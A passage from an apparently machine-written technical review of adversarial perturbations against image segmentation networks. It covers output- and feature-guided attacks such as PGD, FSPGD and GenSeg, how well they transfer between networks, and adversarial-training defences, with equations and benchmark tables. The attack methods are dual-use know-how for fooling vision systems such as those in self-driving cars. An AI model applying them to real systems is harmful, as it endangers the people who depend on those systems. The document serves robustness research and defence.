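# Defences against feature-guided adversarial perturbations in segmentation models, and why detection is hard

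## Segmentation networks, perturbation budgets and kinds of attacker

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Self-driving cars, medical image analysis and remote sensing use neural networks for this task. As with other image networks, an attacker can ruin the output by shifting the image's colours very slightly in a carefully computed pattern, while a person looking at the image notices little or nothing. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. An output-guided attack computes the pattern from the network's final class scores, while a feature-guided attack uses the network's internal description of the image and often works on networks that the attacker has never had access to.

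Defenders have tried training networks on perturbed images, building networks with more stable internal features, cleaning images before the network processes them, and detecting perturbed images so the system can reject them. They have tested most of these defences against output-guided attacks, or on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Direct tests against feature-guided perturbations are much rarer.

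### From street image to label map

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) describes a standard set of street images, recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German. The benchmark scores networks on 19 classes. Each image measures 2048 by 1024 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so one image contains about 2.1 million pixels and 6.3 million numbers.

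The image first enters the encoder, also called the backbone. Most encoders started out as image classifiers. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Shelhamer, Long and Darrell, 2016) showed how to convert a classifier by removing its last layer and rewriting the layers that discard position as convolutions, which apply the same small filter everywhere and so preserve the layout of the scene. Each intermediate layer produces a feature map, which is a grid with a vector of numbers at each location, and the grid gets coarser as the image passes through the network. In the paper's simplest version, one step on the final grid corresponds to 32 pixels, so the street image shrinks to roughly 64 by 32 locations, each with a long vector. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning, but they carry information about content. *FSPGD* (Park, Park and Shin, 2025) found that the vectors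 at two separate cars in one image closely resemble each other.

The decoder is everything after the encoder, and it turns features back into an output the size of the image. Shelhamer and colleagues used a small decoder, in which a single layer computes a score for each class at each coarse location and interpolation spreads the scores over all the pixels. Their better versions also add scores from earlier, finer layers, which sharpens outlines. The raw class scores at each pixel are called logits, and a Cityscapes image with 19 classes has about 40 million of them. The network gives each pixel the class with the highest logit, which produces the label map. If a pixel on a pedestrian's sleeve has a logit of 4.1 for "person" and 3.8 for "road", the network labels it "person", but raising the "road" logit by 0.4 relative to the "person" logit is enough to change the label to "road".

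### Two ways to score the damage

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. Mean intersection over union, or mIoU, starts from a separate score for each class $s$:

$$\text{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{TP_s + FP_s + FN_s}$$

Here $TP_s$ counts the pixels of class $s$ that the network labels correctly, $FP_s$ the pixels of other classes that it labels $s$, and $FN_s$ the pixels of class $s$ that it misses. The mIoU is the average over classes, so each class has equal weight regardless of how many pixels it has.

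Take a label map of 10 by 10 pixels, with 96 pixels of road and a pedestrian of 4 pixels.

| Prediction | Pixel accuracy | Road IoU | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the pedestrian labelled road | 98% | 96/98 = 0.98 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Whole pedestrian labelled road | 96% | 96/100 = 0.96 | 0/4 = 0 | 0.48 |

A network that misses the pedestrian entirely still scores 96% on accuracy. The same gap between accuracy and mIoU appears in real evaluations. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked one of their own hardened networks on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs, with a suite of attacks aimed partly at accuracy and partly at mIoU. Accuracy fell from 92.7% to 71.7%, while mIoU fell much further, from 75.9% to 34.6%.

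Even mIoU can overstate a network's accuracy. Evaluators usually pool the pixel counts over the whole test set before dividing, and Cordts and colleagues warn that this favours objects covering a large image area. Within the class "person", one pedestrian near the camera can outweigh a dozen far away. mIoU also penalises imprecise outlines only lightly. When Shelhamer and colleagues shrank correct label maps by a factor of eight and enlarged them again, the blurred maps still scored 96.4%.

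### The perturbation budget

An attacker free to change the image at will could simply paint the pedestrian out. To make the problem meaningful, researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the most that any colour value may change. The images within that limit form the ε-ball around the original image $x$:

$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' \in [0,1]^D : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

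$D$ is the number of colour values, here 6.3 million. Budgets usually appear as fractions because software rescales colours from 0–255 to 0–1. With ε = 8/255, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and the green and blue values can each change independently by up to 8 as well, at every pixel. The budget limits the size of each change but not how many values change.

A perturbation of 8/255 is better described as easy to overlook than as imperceptible, the word papers routinely use. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested budgets from 0.25 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. They said the changes become visible to the naked eye at 4, and called 32 conspicuous. Even a budget of 0.25, smaller than one step of an ordinary 8-bit image file, caused errors in every network they evaluated.

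Real attackers don't have to keep their perturbations within an ε-ball. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that this kind of limit matches real threats poorly, but defend it as a well-defined test, since a network that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a network is robust under those conditions.

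### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search the ball is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack for image classifiers. It repeats one update:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

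$L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse relative to the correct labels $y$. For segmentation, it is usually cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class), averaged over all pixels. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per colour value, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. Because the attack uses only the sign, every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the ball back to its edge, and the attack also keeps every value within the legal colour range.

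Suppose ε is 8, the step size is 2, a pixel's red value starts at 120, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. Four updates bring the value to 128. A fifth would make it 130, so the projection returns it to 128. Arnab and colleagues used steps of 1 and would stop after ten updates at this budget. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) allowed 300 in *TsallisPGD*.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and reached nearly the same loss each time. They took this as a sign that no gradient-based attack would do much better. However, their evidence came from small classification datasets, and it concerns how well PGD maximises a given loss, not whether that loss is a good choice. In segmentation, average cross-entropy keeps growing at pixels that are already misclassified, so part of each plain PGD step is wasted on them. Later attacks reweight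 the pixels to avoid this. Feature-guided attacks such as FSPGD keep the same loop but replace $L$ with a loss computed on a feature map.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the target network's weights and can run PGD on the target itself. Park and colleagues call this often unrealistic, since outsiders rarely know the details of a deployed model. But Shelhamer and colleagues published their trained networks for anyone to download, and if a company puts one into a product unchanged, anyone can have white-box access to it. Otherwise, white-box attackers are insiders, people who steal the weights, or developers who attack their own system to test it.

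A transfer attacker has no access to the target, so they compute the perturbation on a surrogate network of their own and apply the finished image to the target, hoping it works there too. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has no information about the target or its training data but can build a surrogate that closely resembles the target. These assumptions are in some tension, but public datasets and the small number of popular backbones make the combination plausible. A competent outsider with a graphics card could carry out this attack. Unlike attackers who rely on repeated queries, a transfer attacker doesn't need to interact with the target before the attack.

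Both attackers need control of the digital image before it reaches the network. Users already have this control when they upload their own files, as when someone tries to get a picture past a content filter. An attacker altering the street image would have to tamper with the car's camera feed, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that real adversaries have much financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

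An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds the condition that the attack is constructed after the defence has been completely specified. Being adaptive does not depend on having access to the weights. An attacker with full white-box access who only runs off-the-shelf PGD is not adaptive, but a transfer attacker who places a copy of a published image-cleaning step in front of the surrogate is. Anyone who can read the paper describing a defence could mount an adaptive attack, so Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which requires the defender to assume that the adversary knows the method.

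Arnab and colleagues found that transforming a perturbed image before segmentation made networks much more robust if the attacker had ignored the transformation. Once the attacker included it in the gradient computation, the gains became marginal. The pattern extends well beyond segmentation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, although the papers proposing them had attempted adaptive evaluations. A robustness figure from a non-adaptive test is therefore best read as an upper limit.

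### A hundred thousand decisions at once

Croce and colleagues point out that an attacker has to flip 100,000 or more pixel decisions at the same time to fool a segmentation network, compared with one decision for a classifier. A single perturbation has to flip them all, and a colour change that pushes one pixel towards the wrong class may push its neighbour back towards the right one.

The label a network gives a pixel also depends on the surrounding pixels. In the larger of Shelhamer and colleagues' networks, each coarse score draws on a square of 404 by 404 pixels. When they blanked out the background in test images, mIoU over the object classes fell from 84.8% to 81.0%. Blanking out the objects instead lowered it to 19.8%, so the network relied mainly on the objects themselves. A network trained with the objects blanked out still reached 37.8% from the background alone. Later architectures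 are designed to make more explicit use of context. Song and colleagues argue that this helps a network recover from an attack, because an intact rider is evidence for the damaged motorcycle underneath.

The first systematic attacks on segmentation date from 2017. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017) made pedestrians disappear from the predicted segmentations of Cityscapes images. They gave each person pixel the class of the nearest non-person pixel as its target, so that the false label map looked natural. With a perturbation budget of about 10 on the 0–255 scale, they hid over 85% of person pixels and left more than 97% of the predictions for the other pixels unchanged. As with the four-pixel pedestrian in the table, pixel accuracy would hardly change.

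Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, attacked the whole label map by assigning a wrong class to every pixel outside the background. At each step, they followed the gradient only for pixels that the network still labelled correctly. The mIoU of one network fell from 65.5% to 4.1%. When they shuffled the rows and columns of the same perturbation, the mIoU returned to 65.5%, so the damage came from the pattern and had little to do with the amount of noise.

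They also tried their perturbations on other networks. The score of a network with the same design and a somewhat larger training set fell from 67.1% to 16.4%. A network with a different design but the same type of backbone fell from 70.7% to 45.2%, and one with a different design and backbone fell only about two points, from 76.1% to 74.0%. This weak transfer and the slow progress of plain PGD made segmentation networks look more robust than they were. According to Matyasko and colleagues, segmentation networks were initially believed to be inherently more robust than classifiers because the early attacks were too weak.

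Attackers can also exploit context. In *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Nakka and Salzmann (2019) perturbed small areas of static background and changed the labels of cars and pedestrians elsewhere in the image. The more accurate networks, which relied more on context, were more vulnerable than the simple one. The work was partly motivated by physical attacks, since placing a sticker on a building requires no access to the image file, whereas perturbing the whole image does. An ε-ball does not describe visible stickers and patches, because their colours can change as far as a printer allows and they have to keep working as distance and light vary. Feature-guided perturbations like those of FSPGD are small digital changes to the entire image, and robustness to them does not guarantee robustness to patches.

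## How feature-guided perturbations work and why they transfer

An output-guided attack such as PGD nearly always succeeds on the network that supplied its gradients. Xie and colleagues found that the resulting image is less likely to fool another network. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) also reported low transfer, and suggested that this may be because networks capture spatial context in different ways.

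Feature-guided attacks are meant to fix a weakness of output-guided attacks by computing the loss on a feature map instead of the logits. Whether this should help depends on what causes that weakness.

### What an output-guided attack fits

In *TranSegPGD* (Jia, Gu and colleagues, 2023), adversarial images remained almost as effective when the target model had a different decoder, but were much less effective when it also had a deeper encoder. The images were generated with PGD on PASCAL VOC, with ε = 8/255, using a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 encoder as the surrogate. (PSPNet and DeepLabv3 are two common segmentation designs, and ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are encoders from one family, with 50 and 101 layers.) They reduced the surrogate's mIoU from 78.55 to 4.60 and that of a DeepLabv3 with a ResNet-50 encoder from 78.17 to 5.05. A DeepLabv3 with a ResNet-101 encoder fell only from 80.55 to 38.59,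 which left it more than 33 points above the ResNet-50 version.

*GenSeg* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) attributes poor transfer to the surrogate's decision boundary. PGD on the logits succeeds as soon as a pixel crosses the boundary between, say, "person" and "road" in one network's scores, so it can exploit any quirk of that network that gets the pixel across. Another network's boundary is somewhere else. This explanation is plausible, but it is incomplete if a perturbation transfers between two different decoders with little loss of effect. The quirks probably arise throughout the computation from pixels to logits, most of which happens in the encoder.

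Running an attack for more iterations can make it transfer less well. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, measured transfer during the attack. With a ResNet-50 PSPNet as surrogate, the perturbation began to overfit after about five iterations. It still fooled the surrogate but became less harmful to other networks. With VGG16, an older encoder, they saw no overfitting even after 10,000 iterations. They suspect the overfitting comes from the skip connections in ResNets, which let a signal bypass a block of layers and which VGG lacks.

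The results in *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fit this account, although the paper compares only a few networks. PGD images made using a VGG-based network reduced the mIoU of a ResNet-50 DeepLabv3 from about 75 to 19.9, but images made using the DeepLabv3 reduced the VGG-based network's mIoU only from about 65 to 56.8.

Park and colleagues add an explanation specific to segmentation, which they call intra-class over-consistency. The feature vectors of separate cars resemble each other in a clean image, and they still did after PGD and two segmentation-specific attacks. So an attack tends to affect all the cars in the same way. On this view, a target network that resists the attack at one car will probably resist it at the others.

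### FSPGD's two losses

Park and colleagues used this observation to build an attack called FSPGD (Feature Similarity Projected Gradient Descent). It uses one loss to move features away from their clean values and another to make similar locations less alike. Both losses use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

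Let $f_x(i)$ be the clean feature vector at location $i$ of the chosen layer, $f_a(i)$ the vector at the same location in the perturbed image, and $N$ the number of locations. The external loss is

$$L_{ex} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(f_x(i),\, f_a(i)\big)$$

The attacker maximises this loss, which turns each vector away from its clean direction. At the clean image, every cosine is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the attack has to start from a slightly different point. FSPGD starts from a random point inside the ε-ball.

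The internal loss needs a list of location pairs that belong together. FSPGD takes it from the clean image: the mask $M_B(p,q)$ is 1 if the clean vectors at two different locations $p$ and $q$ have a cosine above 0.5, meaning that they point within 60 degrees of each other, and 0 otherwise. With $K$ the number of selected pairs, counted in both orders,

$$L_{in} = -\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{p \neq q} M_B(p,q)\,\cos\big(f_a(p),\, f_a(q)\big)$$

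Maximising this loss pushes apart vectors that are similar in the surrogate. Neither formula uses labels, so "same class" here means "similar in the surrogate". The mask also has no distance requirement, so it can pair two neighbouring patches of one car as well as patches from two separate cars, although the over-consistency argument is about separate instances.

A schedule combines the losses:

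$$L = \lambda_t L_{ex} + (1-\lambda_t) L_{in}, \qquad \lambda_t = t/T$$

where $t$ is the current iteration and $T$ the total. The first step uses only the internal loss. The weight then shifts steadily, and by the last steps the external loss has nearly all of it.

### A toy example

A simple example is a feature map with three locations, car A, car B and a patch of road, and two numbers per location. The cars' clean vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the mask selects them as a pair. The road's vector has a cosine similarity of 0 with car A and 0.28 with car B, so the mask doesn't pair it with either car. We can compare two ways of perturbing the cars' vectors by the same angle, about 53 degrees.

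| | Clean | Cars turned the same way | Cars turned opposite ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | (1, 0) | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.60, −0.80) |
| Car B | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.35, 0.94) | (0.35, 0.94) |
| Road | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine between the cars | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.54 |
| $L_{ex}$ | −1.00 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| $L_{in}$ | −0.48 | −0.48 | 0.27 |

In the middle column, the features of both cars have moved towards the road's direction. A decoder might well label the cars "road", which would leave an output-guided attack little to gain. But the cars' features are as similar to each other as before, so the internal loss hasn't changed. In the right-hand column, their features are less similar, and the internal loss has risen by 0.75.

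The external loss can't tell the two outcomes apart. Halfway through the schedule, with both losses weighted equally, the combined loss is −0.61 for the middle column and −0.23 for the right-hand one, so the attack favours separating the cars. At the last of 20 steps the gap has shrunk to about 0.04, and the attack is almost entirely about moving vectors away from where they started. (A real attacker can't place the vectors freely, of course. Only the pixels are under the attacker's control, and each pixel affects many locations.)

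### Transfer to undefended networks

Park and colleagues tested FSPGD at ε = 8/255 and gave every attack the same number of iterations. The table shows some of the mIoU scores after the attacks. NI-FGSM is an output-guided attack that adds momentum to the updates, so each step partly continues the previous ones. SegFormer and Mask2Former (here with the Swin-S encoder) are transformers, which use attention to exchange information between locations. Convolutional networks (CNNs) such as PSPNet instead build up information from small neighbourhoods.

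| Dataset | Surrogate → target | Clean | PGD | NI-FGSM | FSPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | PSPNet-ResNet50 → DeepLabv3-ResNet101 | 82.88 | 59.41 | 38.52 | 16.84 |
| VOC | PSPNet-ResNet50 → FCN-VGG16 | 59.80 | 45.70 | 32.94 | 19.75 |
| Cityscapes | PSPNet-ResNet50 → DeepLabv3-ResNet101 | 67.16 | 19.35 | 17.07 | 3.29 |
| Cityscapes | PSPNet-ResNet50 → SegFormer | 60.58 | 48.92 | 44.43 | 41.30 |
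| Cityscapes | PSPNet-ResNet50 → Mask2Former | 68.24 | 59.66 | 50.09 | 47.30 |
| Cityscapes | SegFormer → PSPNet-ResNet50 | 64.62 | 29.94 | 30.27 | 10.09 |
| Cityscapes | SegFormer → Mask2Former | 68.24 | 48.43 | 43.75 | 39.92 |
| Cityscapes | Mask2Former → SegFormer | 60.58 | 49.30 | 45.87 | 36.87 |

FSPGD transfers much better than PGD between CNNs. The DeepLabv3 target on VOC keeps a fifth of its score under FSPGD and more than two thirds under PGD. An attack's strength on the surrogate is a poor predictor of how well it transfers. CosPGD, an output-guided attack that weights pixels by a cosine similarity, reduced the same surrogate to 1.84 mIoU, below FSPGD's 3.39, but left the DeepLabv3 target at 64.37. PGD damaged the surrogate less than CosPGD did but damaged the target more, as one would expect if CosPGD's extra strength comes from fitting the surrogate more closely.

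Perturbations transfer much less effectively from a CNN to a transformer. SegFormer lost only about 19 points, and NI-FGSM, which uses an ordinary output loss, came within about three points of FSPGD. Perturbations crafted on SegFormer, however, cut PSPNet's score from 64.62 to 10.09.

In these tests, the target model seems to account for the weak direction of transfer better than a mismatch between architectures does, since Mask2Former and SegFormer each kept more than half their score when the other was the surrogate. A better surrogate still helps the attack. With a ResNet-101 PSPNet, FSPGD brought both transformers down to about 37. Jia and colleagues saw a similar gap on VOC with an output-guided momentum attack from a ResNet-50 PSPNet, which left DeepLabv3-ResNet101 at 32.63, SegFormer at 43.61 and Segmenter, another transformer, at 54.53.

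FSPGD's lead over PGD may be overstated. Plain PGD left the target at 59.41 in Park and colleagues' experiments, but at 38.59 in Jia and colleagues', which used the same type of surrogate and target on VOC, with the same budget, step size and number of iterations. The two groups attacked different trained networks, but the clean scores differ by only about two points, which hardly seems enough to explain a gap of 21. Against Jia and colleagues' stronger PGD baseline, FSPGD's lead would be about 22 points instead of 43. That is still large, though comparisons across papers are rough.

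### Which part of the objective does the work

Park and colleagues varied which layer the attack used and found that the middle of the encoder gave the best transfer in both CNNs and transformers. They explain that early layers capture only low-level texture, while late layers are specific to the model. Other networks are likely to compute features similar to those in the middle layers, so a perturbation that shifts these features in one model may also shift them in another, leaving the decoder to work from corrupted input. However, the attacker observes the shift only on the surrogate and assumes that it also happens in the target. The fall in the target's mIoU is indirect evidence for this assumption.

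The loss ablation gives less support to the over-consistency argument. The external loss alone was effective, and the internal loss alone was weak. Adding the two with fixed, equal weights did no better than the external loss alone, and only the schedule brought a clear gain. If repetition across similar regions were the main obstacle to transfer, one would expect the internal loss, which targets repetition, to achieve more on its own. A more modest interpretation is that displacing the features accounts for most of the attack's effect, and that separating similar locations first makes the displacement more effective. Park and colleagues did not test a schedule that starts with the external loss, so the evidence for the order is weaker than the evidence for combining the losses.

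FSPGD was not very sensitive to the threshold for pairing locations. Transfer was best at 60 degrees. A looser threshold included unrelated pairs, and a stricter one left too few pairs. FSPGD still beat the output-guided baselines in the comparison at every setting.

### Other feature objectives

GenSeg, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, divides the work in a similar way but trains a generator instead of optimising each image separately. The generator is a network that turns a clean image into a perturbed one in a single pass. A frozen ResNet-50 supplies the features for the training loss. One part of the loss pushes the features at each location away from their clean values, with more weight on locations where they have moved least.

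The other part pushes each location's features away from the prototype of its class, which is the average feature vector for that class, and pulls the prototypes of different classes together. Unlike FSPGD, GenSeg uses the correct label maps to decide which locations belong together, though only while training the generator.

On VOC, again at 8/255, GenSeg lowered the mIoU of seven target networks by 46.0 to 56.2 points. The largest drop, from 82.1 to 25.9, was on a transformer, a Mask2Former with a small Swin encoder. So transformers don't resist feature-guided perturbations in general, even if they resisted FSPGD on Cityscapes. Zhang and colleagues gave the competing iterative attacks only five iterations each, which makes GenSeg's lead over them hard to judge but doesn't affect the drops GenSeg caused.

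GenSeg's ablations, run on Cityscapes against a PSPNet, agree with FSPGD's on the main point. The deviation losses alone lowered the target's score by 47.1 points. Adding the prototype losses increased the drop to 55.4 points, while a combination without the main deviation loss produced a drop of only 33.0. Among single stages of the ResNet-50, the third of four worked best, with a drop of 48.8 points, compared with 44.0 for the second and 47.3 for the fourth. Combining these three stages worked better than using any one alone.

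Zhang and colleagues also tested perturbed images on networks trained on a different dataset from the generator's. Those networks lost between 28% and 46% of their mIoU, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need data resembling the target's.

Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, chose a simpler objective. Their attack, CIRA, draws a random vector and turns the encoder's final features towards it. They reason that in a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly far from that of the clean image's features, so turning towards it moves the features away from the correct description of the image.

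CIRA reduced an undefended PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes from 74.6 to 0.99, at a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. It needs only the encoder, so it takes little compute. But this was a white-box test, and Halmosi and Jelasity did not measure transfer. CIRA acts on the last layer of the encoder, and in Park and colleagues' tests late layers transferred worse than middle ones, so good white-box results are weak evidence of how CIRA would do on an unseen network.

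In *PB-UAP*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for a universal perturbation, meaning one that an attacker can compute once and use on any image. Their method combines a loss on the labels, a loss that separates the final layer's output from its clean value, and a term that enlarges the change in the image's smooth, low-frequency content. None of these acts on the middle of the encoder.

With a budget of 10/255, somewhat larger than in the other tests, a single pattern lowered the score of a ResNet-50 PSPNet on VOC from 71.58 to 16.54. The best of five earlier universal attacks lowered it only to 44.20. Song and colleagues also report strong transfer between segmentation designs, but the networks in that test all had MobileNet encoders. This is the least demanding form of transfer, since even plain PGD transfers easily between networks with the same type of encoder.

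### Better transfer without a feature loss

An earlier attack by Gu and colleagues comes close to contradicting Park and colleagues' conclusion that perturbing the logits alone cannot produce effective transfer. It kept the ordinary output loss, ran many iterations, and randomly rescaled the image and its label map at each one, because segmentation networks recognise objects at several scales. When transferred from a ResNet-50 PSPNet to a ResNet-101 DeepLabv3 on VOC, the attack reduced mIoU to 18.57, compared with 38.98 without rescaling. FSPGD's 16.84 for the same pairing is only slightly lower, and Park and colleagues did not include Gu and colleagues' attack among their baselines.

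*A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) found that several image-classification attacks that use strong spatial transformations did poorly on segmentation because the transformed image no longer lined up with its label map. Transforming the labels along with the image restored the alignment and made the attacks effective.

SegTrans also keeps the output loss and changes the input. At each iteration, it makes several copies of the image that keep only scattered rectangles and black out the rest, then computes the gradients on those copies. The rectangles change every time. The perturbation can't rely on one complete view of the scene, so it should depend less on how the surrogate combines distant parts of an image. It also has to make the model mislabel an object while much of the context that might help the model label it correctly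 is missing.

On VOC, adversarial images that SegTrans generated using a ResNet-50 FCN lowered the score of a ResNet-101 DeepLabv3+ by 62.60 points from 75.62, while PGD lowered it by 37.93. All the targets were CNNs, so these tests don't show whether SegTrans would do better than FSPGD against transformers.

Reweighting pixels in the output loss achieves much less. TranSegPGD, the attack by Jia and colleagues, concentrates on pixels whose predicted probabilities have already moved furthest from their clean values, because these are expected to transfer best. It lowered the ResNet-101 DeepLabv3's score to 36.74, compared with 38.59 under PGD.

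*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) describes a more recent method that adapts the surrogate and leaves the loss unchanged. The method changes the surrogate's weights during the search for a good starting perturbation, so that the perturbation has to work against a changing model. It then restores the original weights and runs an ordinary attack from that starting point. The paper reports a 43.7% reduction in mIoU on Cityscapes.

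The successful methods all make it harder for a perturbation to fit one particular surrogate, and a loss on middle-layer features is one way to do that. Some of the measured gains may instead come from adding more noise. SegTrans images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (lower values mean more noise) of about 30.6 decibels, against roughly 38 for PGD. That is about five times the squared error, even though both attacks respect ε = 8/255. The error can differ under the same limit because an attack can push more of the colour values all the way to it. He and colleagues measured a similar difference between NI-FGSM and PGD, and noted that better transfer came with more visible degradation of the image.

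## Adversarial training for segmentation networks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network with perturbed images throughout training and teaches it to give the correct labels anyway. This is the most successful defence for image classifiers, and segmentation researchers have adapted it. Their versions differ mainly in how they make the perturbed images and how many they use.

### One training step

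The aim is to find weights θ that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta(x')$ is the network's output for the perturbed image $x'$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images $x$ and their label maps $y$. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of this size, so developers approximate it with a few iterations of PGD or a similar attack.

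Suppose the next training image is the street scene with the pedestrian. The weights stay fixed while the attack runs. In each iteration, the network segments the image in a forward pass, and a backward pass gives the gradient that the attack uses to shift the colours. The network then segments the finished perturbed image, and the training code computes the cross-entropy against the original label map, in which the pedestrian's pixels are still labelled "person". One more backward pass gives the gradient with respect to the weights, and the optimiser changes the weights to lower the loss. By the time the same image comes up again, the old perturbation is out of date because the weights have changed, so the attack has to start again.

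Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass per image. An attack with $k$ iterations adds $k$ more of each, so adversarial training takes $k+1$ times as much computation, according to Croce and colleagues. That is about four times as much for three iterations and eight times as much for seven.

This is a bigger problem for segmentation than for classification. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, say that fooling a segmentation network can take more than 100 iterations, which would make training about a hundred times slower. Researchers have sped up adversarial training for classifiers by using single-step attacks, but Gu and colleagues say this doesn't work for segmentation because one step fools too few pixels. The published recipes use only two to seven iterations, so the networks train against much weaker attacks than a determined attacker would use.

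### Sending sensitive pixels to a separate branch

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020) made the first thorough attempt at adversarial training for segmentation in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*. Their baseline, which later papers call PGD-AT, perturbs half the images in each batch and leaves the other half clean to protect accuracy on ordinary images. The attack is PGD without the random start. It takes three steps of 0.01 with a maximum perturbation of 0.03 (just under 8/255), so a colour value reaches that limit only if all three steps change it in the same direction.

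Xu and colleagues' main proposal, DDC-AT, tries to reduce the conflict between clean and perturbed images. The network labels some pixels differently once an attack has perturbed the image, and Xu and colleagues argue that it is hard to train both versions of such a pixel in the same output layers. They therefore give the network two output branches on top of a shared encoder. The auxiliary branch handles the clean versions of pixels whose labels change, such as a pixel on a pedestrian's sleeve that the perturbation turns from "person" into "road". The main branch handles all other clean pixels and all perturbed pixels.

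A third branch learns to predict which clean pixels are sensitive. Its training labels are the differences between the predictions for the clean and the perturbed image. As the network improves, fewer clean pixels change label, and this branch marks fewer pixels as sensitive. After training, the developer keeps only the main branch, so the finished network is no slower than before.

On VOC, an undefended PSPNet scored 5.4 mIoU under a six-step attack. PGD-AT raised this to 27.9 and DDC-AT to 33.8, and DDC-AT also did better on clean images, with 76.0 against 74.3. However, these are averages of two training runs, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 4.0 under attack, so a gap of 5.9 points isn't very convincing. Two other ways of dividing the pixels scored 30.4 and 31.8, which makes it even harder to attribute the gain to the division Xu and colleagues chose. The Cityscapes results varied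 less between runs, but the gap was smaller, with 25.8 for PGD-AT and 28.7 for DDC-AT. Much stronger attacks later reduced the scores of both kinds of network to almost zero.

### Reweighting pixels during the attack

Gu and colleagues changed the attack used in training and left the network alone. To waste less effort on pixels that are already misclassified, SegPGD splits the loss into two parts, one for the pixels that are still correct ($P^T$) and one for those that are already wrong ($P^F$):

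$$L = \frac{1-\lambda_t}{HW}\sum_{j\in P^T} L_j + \frac{\lambda_t}{HW}\sum_{k\in P^F} L_k, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

$H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image, $t$ is the current iteration and $T$ is the total number of iterations. In a three-step attack, λ takes the values 0, 1/6 and 1/3. The first step ignores wrong pixels, the second gives a correct pixel five times the weight of a wrong one, and the third gives it twice the weight. Ignoring wrong pixels at every step works less well, because some of them return to the correct label.

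SegPGD-AT uses the SegPGD attack in training and again perturbs half the images. Gu and colleagues compared it with PGD-AT by running 100 iterations of PGD against PSPNets trained with each method.

| Training recipe | VOC mIoU | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, 3 steps | 13.89 | 3.95 |
| SegPGD-AT, 3 steps | 14.49 | 13.04 |
| PGD-AT, 7 steps | 16.97 | 22.80 |
| SegPGD-AT, 7 steps | 19.23 | 23.13 |

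On Cityscapes, reweighting helped a lot when the attack had three steps but hardly at all when it had seven. Increasing plain PGD from three steps to seven added almost 19 points. This fits SegPGD's purpose of doing the same damage in fewer iterations, and it suggests that a developer who can run seven steps has less need of it. The VOC results are less clear because all four networks scored within about five points of each other.

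### Clean images in the batch

All three recipes so far train on an even mix of clean and perturbed images. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, tested whether the mix matters. They trained new PGD-AT networks with the same settings, except that every image was perturbed. They then ran ten attacks on both versions at 8/255 and counted the most damaging result for each image.

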